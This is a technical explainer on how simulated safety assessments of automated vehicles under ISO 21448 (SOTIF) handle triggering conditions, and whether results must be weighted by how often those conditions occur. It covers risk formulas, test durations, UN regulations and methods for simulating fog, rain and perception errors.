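# Whether triggering conditions must be weighted by their probability of occurrence in simulated safety assessments of automated vehicles

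## What are triggering conditions, and what can a simulation say about them?

A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as fog, low sun or a slow car just around a bend, that exposes a weakness in an automated vehicle even though all its parts are working as designed. The term comes from ISO 21448, the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Developers can reproduce such a condition in a simulator, run the vehicle's software through it many times and count the collisions. The count shows how often the vehicle collides when the condition is present, but the danger on real roads also depends on how often the condition occurs. It is disputed whether a simulated safety assessment must always account for that frequency.

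### Faults and insufficiencies

An automated driving system senses its surroundings with cameras, radar or laser scanners, plans a path, and operates the steering and brakes. Any of its components can break. The car industry's long-standing standard for this, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), or ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, whether from random hardware failures or systematic failures. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, such as a flipped bit in a memory cell or a software deadlock.

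An automated vehicle can hit someone even when nothing in it has broken. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a car turning right at a T-junction. Its software correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian but failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross. The car did not slow down, and the human driver took over. Insufficiencies like this seem to be more common than faults. Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions on which automated driving ended early) that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021, and attributed five times as many to insufficiencies as to faults. The ratio is rough because they found many of the companies' descriptions ambiguous.

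ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this second kind of problem. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification, such as a missing instruction for what the car should do at an uncommon road sign, or a limit of technical performance, such as a sensor's range.

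The boundary between the two standards is not sharp. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they call for different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of sensor problems, assigns a photodetector's loss of sensitivity to ISO 26262, dirt on a radar's cover to ISO 21448, and a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside to both. One practical difference is that hardware parts have failure rates, which engineers express in failures per billion hours, whereas no supplier can specify how often a car will encounter fog.

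### From condition to harm

ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. (The full definition also covers a system's inability to catch foreseeable misuse by its user, which is not relevant here.) In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a car ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever led to this mistake, and the insufficiency is the inaccurate perception. ISO also counts direct misuse, such as a driver switching on a highway function in a town, as a potential triggering condition, and allows for several conditions that build up gradually.

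A functional insufficiency and a triggering condition cause harm only in combination. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, imagine a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This usually has no consequence, but if a slower vehicle is ahead in the same lane on a curve, the radar detects it late, the car brakes late, and a rear-end collision follows. The same bend and slow vehicle would not be a triggering condition for a car whose radar has a wider field of view. Triggering conditions are therefore always specific to a given system, and road and weather data alone are not enough to list them. The same holds when the insufficiency is a gap in the specification. In a case study in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), the specification does not include the concept of an occluded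 area that might hide a pedestrian, and the triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in such an area.

The next link, hazardous behaviour, turns out to have no definition at all. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, a close reading of the standard from the German Aerospace Center, point out that ISO 21448 builds its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and insufficiency on the phrase, and that neither standard explains it. Defining it by its causes would be circular. They start from the far end of the chain instead and work backwards:

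- **Harm** is physical injury or damage to people's health. A dented bumper does not count.
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm.
- **Hazardous behaviour** is behaviour of the driving function that can lead to a hazard. Omissions count, and make up a good share of it.
- A **hazardous event** is the moment at which a hazard coincides with a scenario in which it can lead to harm.

A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, and the vehicle behaves hazardously. This behaviour creates a hazard, which leads to a hazardous event if the surroundings are such that someone could be hurt. Luck or quick braking may still prevent harm.

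### Ice on the truck ahead

Putze and colleagues illustrate this with an automated vehicle driving behind a truck that carries plates of ice. The vehicle has two insufficiencies from its design. Its sensors can observe the load of a vehicle in front only to a limited extent, which is a performance insufficiency. Its specification also contains a poor evasive manoeuvre for when a load falls off.

Ice lying on the truck is enough to trigger the first insufficiency. The vehicle does not register the ice and so does not adjust its distance to the truck. This failure to adjust is the hazardous behaviour, and the resulting inappropriate distance is the hazard. Nobody is in immediate danger until the ice comes loose. The hazard then becomes a hazardous event, in which the plates of ice may hit the vehicle and injure the people inside.

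The second insufficiency is in the design of the evasive manoeuvre that the vehicle starts when the ice is already falling. Evading is often the right thing to do, but this manoeuvre can go wrong in two ways. It may endanger a vehicle in the next lane, which can lead to a side collision or, if a basic accident-avoidance system cuts the manoeuvre short to prevent one, a collision with the ice. The vehicle may also begin to swerve. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023), presented at a summer school, gives a version of the example in which swerving becomes a hazardous event when there is ice on the road and no structural barrier between the two directions of traffic. The vehicle may then roll over or meet oncoming traffic.

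The two insufficiencies therefore lead to four kinds of harm. One of these, injury from the ice itself, can happen by two routes, so its total probability must include both. The example also treats collisions as harm-producing outcomes at the end of the chain, whereas ISO's own examples list them among the hazards. Putze and colleagues prefer their approach because it allows for countermeasures, such as emergency braking, up to the moment of impact.

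Four quantities attach to different places along the chain. The table sets them out for the first route and for the side collision.

| Quantity | Where it enters | Ice strikes the vehicle (distance not adjusted) | Side collision (evasive manoeuvre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | the triggering condition | ice lies on the truck ahead | ice falls from the truck ahead |
| Exposure | the scenario in which the hazard can do harm | ice falls from the truck | another vehicle is in the next lane |
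| Controllability | between hazardous event and harm | emergency braking | for instance, the other driver makes room |
| Severity | the harm | injuries from the ice | injuries from the collision |

Falling ice appears twice, once under exposure and once under occurrence. The two terms describe roles in a causal chain, and the same physical event can play either. One can tell which role a condition plays by asking what the vehicle would have done without it. Without ice on the truck, the following distance would have been adequate, so the ice on the truck is the trigger. If the ice had stayed on the truck, the vehicle would still have followed too closely, but the ice would have caused no harm, so the fall belongs to exposure.

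Under ISO 26262, analysts grade a hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure here means being in a situation that becomes hazardous if a component fails. Putze and colleagues adapt this definition to SOTIF by replacing the failure with hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 later added a fourth factor, occurrence. Putze and colleagues define it, using the words of a note in the standard, as the probability of encountering a triggering condition while the function is in operation.

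Exposure is easily confused with the frequency of the trigger. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the components of risk under ISO 26262 as severity, controllability and "Occurrence (referred to as 'Exposure')", with no separate term for the trigger's frequency. Even Putze and colleagues write of their own example that the exposure "is determined by the occurrences of its triggering conditions". One does depend on the other, since ice can fall only from a truck that carries some, and the exposure on the first route must be calculated for trucks with ice on them. But a truck might carry its ice for hours and shed it within seconds, so an estimate that uses one frequency in place of the other could be wrong by a wide margin.

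### What a simulated run measures

In ISO's sense, a scenario is a sequence of scenes over a stretch of time, with the actions and events that connect them. A scene is a snapshot of road, weather and traffic. The operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is designed for. Conrad and Schildbach give a sample domain for a set of highway functions: divided German motorways, no pedestrians or cyclists, air temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, a friction coefficient between 0.15 and 1.2, and speeds up to 130 km/h. This list sets limits on the conditions but doesn't include how often they occur. A road as slippery as ice and a dry road are both within the domain. Many potential triggering conditions are too, such as a wrong-way driver or an object falling from a truck, which Conrad and Schildbach name for the path-planning software they study.

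The domain does affect the frequencies, though. Putze and colleagues note that a system that operates only in traffic jams, or prefers highway routes, will drive behind trucks more or less often than one that does neither.

Waiting on real roads for ice to fall would take a long time. In scenario-based simulation, an engineer writes the scenario in a form that a simulator can execute, adds the condition and runs the driving software. ISO lists injecting potential triggering conditions as one way to test a system, and notes that only simulation provides a complete and objective scene. On the road, the engineer has only the sensor output, which is partial and may be wrong. In a simulator, the engineer can compare that output with the actual simulated scene, and can repeat the same run with and without the ice.

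The simplest use of such a run is to get a yes-or-no result. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (2026), a scenario file runs in a 3D engine until the scenario completes or times out, and the scenario counts as a triggering condition if the vehicle violates a safety constraint at any moment. This usage is looser than ISO's, in which a triggering condition is one specific condition within a scenario. The difference doesn't matter when looking for weaknesses, but it becomes a problem when estimating frequency, because a scenario specified down to the position of every object will practically never recur.

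Repeating the simulation with different speeds and gaps gives the proportion of runs that end in injury. As an invented example, suppose ice falls from the truck in each of 1,000 runs and 50 of them end in injury. The conditional harm probability is then 5%. If the vehicle encounters falling ice once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the runs are representative of those encounters, the results imply five injuries per million hours. If it encounters falling ice once in ten million hours, the same results imply five injuries per billion hours.

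Putze and colleagues put the same point in general form. Write $T$ for a triggering condition, $B$ for a hazardous behaviour, $E$ for a hazardous event and $H$ for the harm. Then

$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T).$$

The sum covers all known combinations that can lead to the harm, assuming that no unknown ones do. It gives an upper bound because two combinations can occur together, and adding their probabilities then counts the overlap twice. The first factor, $P(T)$, is the probability that the triggering condition occurs. Imposing the condition in a simulator sets $P(T)$ to one. If everything else varies as it would on the road, the runs estimate the combined effect of the other three factors. If the engineer also fixes the surroundings, say by placing a car in the next lane every time, the result omits the exposure as well, so two frequencies are missing.

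Both standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A developer who sets a numerical acceptance criterion (the level of risk the system must not exceed) will usually state it per hour or per kilometre of driving. A figure of 5% given falling ice is not yet in either of those units. Putze and colleagues noted in half a sentence that a 2021 risk study by de Gelder and colleagues had simulated two triggering conditions "without considering their probability of occurrence". Must an assessor who imposes a triggering condition in simulation always weight the result by that probability, or is the conditional result enough for some purposes?

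## Does ISO 21448 require the probability of occurrence?

ISO 21448 does not require developers to quantify how often a triggering condition occurs, because it lets them assess risk qualitatively. But if a developer sets a numerical limit on harm, the assessment has to account for that frequency. The developer can either estimate it or drive far enough on real roads for the triggering conditions to occur at their natural rate.

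### What the clauses ask for

The standard consists of binding clauses and informative annexes. Putze and colleagues found that only the subsection on objectives in each clause contains requirements (sentences with "shall"). They consider these objectives abstract and find that the standard has few requirements compared with ISO 26262.

Putze and colleagues took their definition of occurrence from a note in Clause 6.3, which covers identifying hazards. The standard also shows occurrence in its diagrams but never formally defines the term. The note does not specify whether the probability is per hour, per journey or over the vehicle's lifetime, so an assessor who wants to use it has to choose one.

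In the first evaluation of risk, covered by Clause 6.4, developers ask whether each hazardous event could harm anyone and whether the people involved can generally control it. If the event is harmless or generally controllable, they document the evidence and need not pursue the event further. Otherwise they must set an acceptance criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) follows ISO's example of an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason. A car behind may run into the braking car. This can cause harm and drivers cannot generally prevent it, so unintended braking stays in the analysis.

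Exposure plays no part in deciding whether the analysis continues. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, list evaluating exposure as one of the objectives of Clause 6, but they too say that only severity and controllability determine whether to continue. Putze and colleagues see this as a possible step back from ISO 26262, under which exposure helps determine how strict the development process must be, and they object that ISO gives no general reason for the change.

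Leaving out exposure at this stage is cautious in that nobody can dismiss a dangerous event just because it is rare. Treating controllability as a yes-or-no question is less cautious because, as Putze and colleagues point out, "controllable in general" allows a small probability of harm. If drivers cope with an event 999 times in 1,000 and the event happens every day across a large fleet, some people will be injured, yet a developer who ignores frequency could discard the event at this first step.

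Clause 6.5 allows qualitative or quantitative acceptance criteria, although all four approaches that ISO names lead to numbers. A developer may require the vehicle to be at least as good as existing systems, to prevent more harm than it causes, or to carry as little risk as reasonably practicable. The fourth approach, minimal endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.

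Clause 7 covers triggering conditions. Developers must search systematically for these conditions and the insufficiencies they activate, then evaluate scenarios that contain them. The vehicle's response is acceptable if the residual risk of a hazardous event is lower than the acceptance criteria and there is no known scenario "that could lead ...". The second requirement seems to guard against a low average risk that hides a high risk to a few people. A car that often failed to detect wheelchair users might still have a low overall rate of harm because it would meet few of them, but the risk to those few would be unreasonable.

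Czarnecki and Kuwajima read Clause 7 as requiring developers to estimate how likely hazards are to result from the triggering conditions they have found, because otherwise they could not compare the risk with the acceptance criteria. Putze and colleagues conclude that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 all permit a purely qualitative evaluation. Both readings can be right if a verbal grade such as "very rare" counts as an estimate of likelihood, in which case developers must consider the probability of occurrence but can do so without measuring it.

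Clause 9 then calls for a strategy to show that the vehicle meets the criteria. Developers set validation targets, such as a number of hours to drive without a certain event, and justify the effort they assign to each. According to a note, they may consider exposure, controllability and severity to reduce this effort.

### The formula in Annex C.2

A developer might decide that the vehicle must cause no more than one serious injury in ten million hours of driving. Putze and colleagues point out that such a criterion requires a numerical estimate of the residual risk, and therefore of its components.

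In principle the developer could avoid estimating the components by driving the finished vehicle until the injury rate was clear. At 95% confidence, this would take about 30 million hours without a single serious injury. Since nobody can test every version of an automated vehicle for that long, Annex C.2 of the standard shows how to convert the criterion into a limit on something more frequent:

$$A_H = R_{HB}\cdot P(E\mid HB)\cdot P(C\mid E)\cdot P(S\mid C)$$

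- $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of the harm.
- $R_{HB}$ is the rate of the hazardous behaviour.
- $P(E\mid HB)$ is the probability that the vehicle is in surroundings where the behaviour can do harm.
- $P(C\mid E)$ is the probability that nobody manages to control the situation.
- $P(S\mid C)$ is the probability that the outcome is as severe as the criterion specifies.

The following figures are invented. The hazardous behaviour is unintended hard braking, and $A_H$ is $10^{-7}$ serious injuries per hour. Another car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 5% of the collisions cause a serious injury. The three probabilities multiply to 0.001, so the tolerable rate of unintended braking is

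$$R_{HB} = \frac{10^{-7}}{0.2\times 0.1\times 0.05} = 10^{-4}\ \text{per hour},$$

or once in 10,000 hours.

The next step is to work out how long a test must last. ISO assumes that the events follow a Poisson distribution, which means that they happen independently and at a constant average rate. A vehicle with rate $R_{HB}$ then has a probability of $e^{-R_{HB}\tau}$ of driving for $\tau$ hours without any such event. If the developer wants confidence $\alpha$ that the true rate is no higher than the limit, this probability must not exceed $1-\alpha$, which gives

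$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{R_{HB}}.$$

With 95% confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3, and the vehicle has to drive about 30,000 hours without braking for no reason. This is a thousandth of the effort needed to test for injuries directly. (Betschinske and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the permitted probability of error, so their version has $-\ln(\alpha)$ at the top. A reader who mixed up the two conventions would calculate a test of about 500 hours.)

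If the vehicle brakes for no reason during the 30,000 hours, it fails the test. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending the test after a failure, because the extra chances to pass would raise the probability of approving an unsafe system. A developer could plan from the start to allow one such event, but by the same Poisson calculation the test would then take about 47,000 hours.

A simpler example in the same annex leaves out the three conditional probabilities. It takes the average distance driven between rear-end collisions from traffic statistics and requires that an emergency braking system brake unintentionally no more often than human drivers cause such collisions. Betschinske and colleagues note that this requirement is conservative because not every unintended braking leads to a collision.

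### Where occurrence is hidden

The formula in Annex C.2 has no term for the triggering condition. It begins with the rate of hazardous behaviour, and that rate already depends on how often the trigger occurs. For a single triggering condition $T$ with frequency $\lambda_T$,

$$R_{HB} = \lambda_T\cdot P(HB\mid T).$$

If several conditions can provoke the behaviour, each one contributes a product of this kind.

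In a road test, the developer does not need to separate the two factors. If the vehicle drives 30,000 hours on routes and in weather typical of its later use, it meets each triggering condition about as often as customers will, apart from random variation. The result therefore reflects how often each condition occurs, and nobody has to estimate it. This only works if the test is representative, which the developer has to justify, for instance by the choice of routes. A test driven entirely in summer would provide no evidence about ice.

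A simulation that imposes the condition leaves out $\lambda_T$. Suppose the vehicle from the calculation above brakes for no reason in 2% of simulated runs with low sun behind an overhead sign. If this combination occurs once in 1,000 hours, the resulting rate of unintended braking is $2\times10^{-5}$ per hour, a fifth of the tolerable rate. If it occurs once in 100 hours, the rate is $2\times10^{-4}$ per hour, twice the tolerable rate, even though the simulation result is the same.

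ISO makes this separation in Annex C.6.3.2, which is only informative. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the annex expresses the expected rate of hazardous behaviour as the frequency of the trigger multiplied by the probability of the behaviour given the trigger. Its example is a collision after a vehicle detects an object late or not at all, which can happen only if there is an object to detect. Developers may estimate the two factors separately and by different methods. If each estimate has a confidence of 97.5%, the confidence in the combined result is at least 95%, because the two 2.5% error probabilities add up to at most 5%.

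Splitting the rate can also save road testing when the first event in the chain is more frequent than the last. Betschinske and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that sometimes falsely predicts a collision but brakes after only some of these predictions. False predictions are therefore more frequent than false braking, so a developer can verify a limit on them sooner. (The "trigger" here is an event inside the software, which stretches ISO's definition of a triggering condition.) But the developer must also know how often a false prediction leads to braking. Estimating this from the same road tests requires more driving, and recordings from an older model help only if its false predictions resemble the new model's.

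### Missing conditions and missing sums

Putze and colleagues object to the Annex C.2 formula because the chain rule for joint probabilities conditions each factor on all the earlier ones. The last factor should therefore be $P(S\mid C,E,HB)$, the probability of the severity given the loss of control, the surroundings and the behaviour. ISO's $P(S\mid C)$ is correct only if severity does not depend on the surroundings or the behaviour once control is lost.

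They will often make a difference, and the same applies to controllability. The driver behind can usually cope if the car in front brakes gently without reason, but has much less time if it brakes at full force. The calculation above assumed that 10% of following drivers fail to avoid a collision. If this figure came from records of mostly gentle braking, and the true figure for the hard braking under test were 30%, the tolerable rate would fall to a third and the test would have to last about 90,000 hours instead of 30,000.

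The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, while the limit $A_H$ applies to harm from all causes. In the truck example, falling ice could injure the vehicle's occupants by two routes. A developer who applied the formula to each route separately, using the full limit both times, could approve a vehicle that causes up to twice the acceptable harm. Putze and colleagues note that the annex does not mention this omission as a simplification. Their own formula corrects both errors by summing over all known combinations of triggering condition, behaviour and event.

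A developer can make the same mistake within a single behaviour. If low sun, spray and shadows can all make the vehicle brake for no reason, they share the limit of once in 10,000 hours. A developer who checked each cause against the whole limit could miss that together they exceed it.

Putze and colleagues also object that the annex treats its conditional probabilities as known from field data, although these can depend on the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues add that the formula does not account for how uncertain these probabilities are, but they still regard it as a practical way to reduce testing, provided that developers check the dependencies.

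None of this invalidates the binding clauses, since Annex C.2 is only an example with artificial values. However, a developer cannot obtain a sound estimate of risk by copying that example.

### Other standards and regulations

ISO 21448 matters legally because regulators refer to it. UN Regulation 157, on the approval of automated lane keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in the standard. German law goes further. According to Putze and colleagues, the ordinance on motor vehicles with autonomous driving functions requires a safety assessment that reflects the state of the art, and complying with ISO 21448 is sufficient. In principle, a manufacturer can therefore meet this requirement by following a standard that allows a qualitative evaluation of risk.

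ISO has since issued a technical specification for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083, which appeared in Britain as BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025). Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of it on Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. According to the draft, the appropriate amount of road testing for these systems is about the same as for current Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise throughout. Yet the usual way of deriving a validation target would require an unfeasible amount of driving for Level 3. If road testing stays at the Level 2 amount, other evidence must make up the difference, and simulation of triggering conditions is an obvious source.

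The newest rules are the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which the UN adopted on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One is a global technical regulation, which countries including the United States can incorporate into their own law. The other is a regulation on vehicle approval, provisionally numbered 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying agreement of this second regulation on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

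These rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the January draft of the global regulation, explains that manufacturers must show any residual risk is below the level of "unreasonable", but that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must also describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting.

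According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. Simulation counts as evidence, but UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A simulator can credibly show what happens in fog without showing how common fog is. An assessor may therefore have good reason to ask how often such conditions occur when a manufacturer uses simulation results to argue that the residual risk is low.

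The drafters were also preparing a guidance document on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to provide. They planned to submit it to the responsible UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

ISO 21448 is under revision. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025 in *Road vehicles*, and ISO reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The scope of the new edition is identical to that of the 2022 edition, so it does not indicate whether ISO will define occurrence or correct the formula in Annex C.2.

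## How are triggering conditions modelled in simulation?

Engineers can simulate fog in four ways. They can change a property of the simulated world, render foggy images for the vehicle's real perception software, add statistical errors to a list of detected objects, or shorten the sensors' range. These methods differ in the resources they require and in how closely the simulated fog resembles real fog. Engineers can use any of them to study how the vehicle behaves in fog, but not to estimate how often it will encounter fog.

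The methods act at different stages of the vehicle's data processing. The sensors produce raw data, such as a camera image or a point cloud from a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The perception software turns this data into a list of the position, size and type of each road user, called an object list. The planning software then decides how to drive.

A simulator has an exact list of every object in the scene. The simulations that need the least computation pass this list to the planning software after removing objects that are hidden or outside the sensors' field of view. *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) calls this "ideal sensing" and warns that it makes safety assessments too optimistic. A simulated car with ideal sensing detects a pedestrian as reliably in thick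 fog as on a clear day.

| Where the condition enters | What the engineer supplies | What the planning software receives | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World parameter | friction, visibility, brightness | often still a perfect object list | very low | many parameters have no effect on perception |
| Rendered sensor data | a 3D scene, weather and a physical sensor model | whatever the real perception software detects | high | artificial data may cause different errors from real data |
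| Perception error model | error statistics or a causal model | a list with missing, misplaced or wrongly sized objects | low per run, but building the model takes data or expertise | covers only the kinds of error that someone has modelled |
| Direct limit | a shorter range or a noise level | the results of degraded sensing | low | no link to a particular condition |

### Changing the simulated world

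Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, added triggering conditions to a commercial test tool from AVL. They translate each condition into limits on the tool's existing parameters. Heavy snow, for example, limits visibility to 500 m, keeps brightness between 1 and 2,000 lux and applies a reduction factor of 0.8 to road friction. If friction falls to 0.8 of its normal value, braking distance grows by a quarter.

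The tool runs each scenario with and without the potential triggering condition. If the vehicle performs worse with the condition, it is an actual triggering condition for that vehicle. Repeating the test with other values of the condition shows at what value the vehicle starts to perform worse.

The tool can also combine conditions. For heavy snow at night, it takes the stricter limit for each parameter, so the brightness is below 1 lux. This method is simple but omits effects that arise only when both conditions are present, such as snowflakes reflecting the headlights back into the camera.

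A world parameter has an effect only if some other part of the simulation uses it. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes how weather could affect the emergency braking of a test robot with four lidars. Heavy rain makes the road slippery, so the robot may not stop in time. Heavy snow can shorten the lidars' range so much that the robot detects an obstacle too late. In heavy fog, the lidars may register droplets as an object, causing the robot to brake unnecessarily. An engineer can simulate the slippery road by lowering its friction, but the other two effects require a model of how snow and fog cause sensor errors.

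### Rendering what the sensors receive

A simulator can also generate raw sensor data and feed it to the real perception software. Engineers then do not need to predict which errors the software will make. If it mistakes a patch of fog for a truck, that mistake appears in the simulation.

*VIVID*, a white paper from a German-Japanese research project (Aust, Amano and colleagues, 2023), describes a rain model for lidar and radar. The user chooses a rain rate, and the model generates each raindrop, drawing its size from a known distribution. It then traces the sensor's rays through the rain. When a ray hits a drop, the model calculates how much of the signal the drop scatters back and how much is lost. For fog, the user chooses a visibility distance instead of a rain rate.

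The teams measured rain in test facilities, including a Japanese hall about 18 m high that reproduces many properties of natural rainfall. They validate their sensor models in the laboratory, then on a proving ground and finally in traffic, starting each stage only after the previous one has succeeded. Otherwise, if simulated and real data differed in a busy street, nobody could tell which of many effects was responsible.

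For a proving ground in Japan, simulated lidar data differed from real data by about 9% in both the number of points and their intensity. For the camera, simulated and measured brightness agreed to within about 20%. Aust and colleagues do not think they can realistically do better, because the measured brightness itself varies by 20%.

These percentages describe the signal, but they do not show whether the perception software would make the same mistakes on simulated and real data. A small difference in brightness may not matter for a car in plain view but could decide whether the software detects a pedestrian in dark clothes. The project therefore also compares the output of recognition software on real and simulated data. Aust and colleagues add that a sensor model is valid only for specified phenomena or a specified use. The lidar comparison modelled daylight, so its 9% error does not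 indicate how well the model simulates fog.

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) cites further evidence of a gap between real and synthetic images. Talwar and colleagues trained perception software on each kind and found that it did not transfer well to the other.

Rendering still has an advantage over testing perception software on recorded images. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) points out that the car in a recording follows the same route whatever the software detects. In a simulator, a late detection changes how the car drives and therefore what its sensors receive next, so a small error can grow.

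*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied the weather in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that fog density and the height of the sun had the largest effect on how well the perception software detected and located objects. One of the difficult scenarios had perfect weather, but a parked ambulance partly hid a stop sign, and the software detected the sign so late that a car driving at 30 mph could have been in danger.

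CARLA's weather settings are percentages, and one scenario in this study has a precipitation of 66.67%, but weather services record rain in millimetres per hour and visibility in metres. Anyone looking up how often such a scenario occurs must first work out which rainfall rate the setting corresponds to.

The main drawback of rendering is the computing power it requires. Fei and colleagues consider it invaluable for investigating rare cases, but too demanding of graphics processors to simulate the huge numbers of variations needed for UN Regulation 157 and the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP.

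### Adding errors to the object list

A perception error model is a statistical model that adds the kinds of error real perception software would make to the simulator's perfect object list, without using images. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used an early version with hand-designed error models. Piazzoni and colleagues later derived such models from recorded data.

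*CoPEM* (2022), which extends the idea to cooperative perception, defines such a model as a set of pairs:

$$\text{PEM} = \{(d_c,\, p_c) : c \in C\}$$

The set $C$ contains the conditions that affect perception. For each condition $c$, the detection model $d_c$ determines whether the vehicle detects an object, and $p_c$ is the distribution of errors in a detected object's properties, such as its position.

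To fit their model, Piazzoni and colleagues used 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and labelled with the objects actually present. They ran the recordings through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared its object lists with the labels. They define each condition by the object's position around the car, in sectors of 30 degrees and rings of 10 m, and by how much of the object is visible, in four levels. A grid reaching 100 m would have 480 combinations. Since some combinations contain little or no data, the researchers smooth each estimate using the neighbouring ones.

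In the detection model, missing an object at one moment changes the probability of missing it at the next. For example, suppose the software updates its list 20 times a second and misses a car in 10% of updates. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the car for a whole second would be $0.1^{20}$, or practically zero. If a missed car has a 90% chance of staying missed at the next update, the probability is $0.1\times0.9^{19}$, or about 1.4%. The average detection rate is the same in both cases, but a planner that can ignore a gap of a twentieth of a second may not be able to handle a gap of a full second.

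Piazzoni and colleagues tested three sets of sensors in three scenarios, running each combination 500 times. In the first scenario a pedestrian stepped into the road, in the second the car approached a slower vehicle, and the third combined the two. With only a front camera, the car came within a metre of an obstacle in 99.2%, 61.6% and 59.0% of runs, respectively. With lidar alone, or with camera, lidar and radar together, this never happened. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did but put the pedestrian in the wrong place, an error that comparing detection rates would not have revealed.

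The model adds errors only to objects that exist, so it cannot simulate false detections such as ISO's example of a car that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The model also omits weather, which Piazzoni and colleagues leave to future work. Adding weather would take much more data, since their 1,000 scenes amount to less than six hours of driving.

They consider a perception error model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with its real perception system. Checking this for a model fitted to real data requires physical tests. They describe an easier but weaker check, which is whether the model's errors have the same size and distribution as the real ones. They also cite Innes and Ramamoorthy, who argue that a simulation need not look realistic as long as the planning software receives errors with the right distribution. However, engineers are unlikely to have the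 right distribution for a rare condition. For example, they would need to record a lot of driving in fog before they could simulate fog in this way.

### From fog to a missed car

Fei and colleagues, from Volvo Cars, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the software company Zenseact, avoid this problem by calculating camera errors from their physical causes. Their model is a Bayesian network, a graph of random variables in which each variable depends directly only on its immediate causes. The probability of any combination of values is then a product:

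$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(x_i)$ stands for the direct causes of $x_i$. (Other researchers learn such networks from data. Adee and Gansch (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, do so to find unknown triggering conditions.) In this network, the causes lead to errors by way of contrast, sharpness and the overlap of vehicles in the image.

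Contrast determines whether the camera system detects an object. The object's initial contrast with its background is very low for, say, a black car in front of a black wall. Fog scatters light, so the contrast falls with distance. Scratches and droplets on the lens, from rain or the spray of the car ahead, reduce it further. In darkness, the sensor also adds noise, so the model calculates the ratio of contrast to noise. It treats a ratio below 3 as insufficient for detection and a ratio above 6 as normally sufficient. For contrast itself, on a normalised scale, the corresponding values are 10 and 30. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has sponsored a study of how lasting degradation such as scratches affects cameras, radar and lidar.

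In a hypothetical example, a car has a contrast of 80 at close range, and fog halves it every 50 m. At 50 m the contrast is 40, and the system usually detects the car. At 100 m it is 20, and detection is uncertain. Beyond 150 m it is below 10, and detection typically fails.

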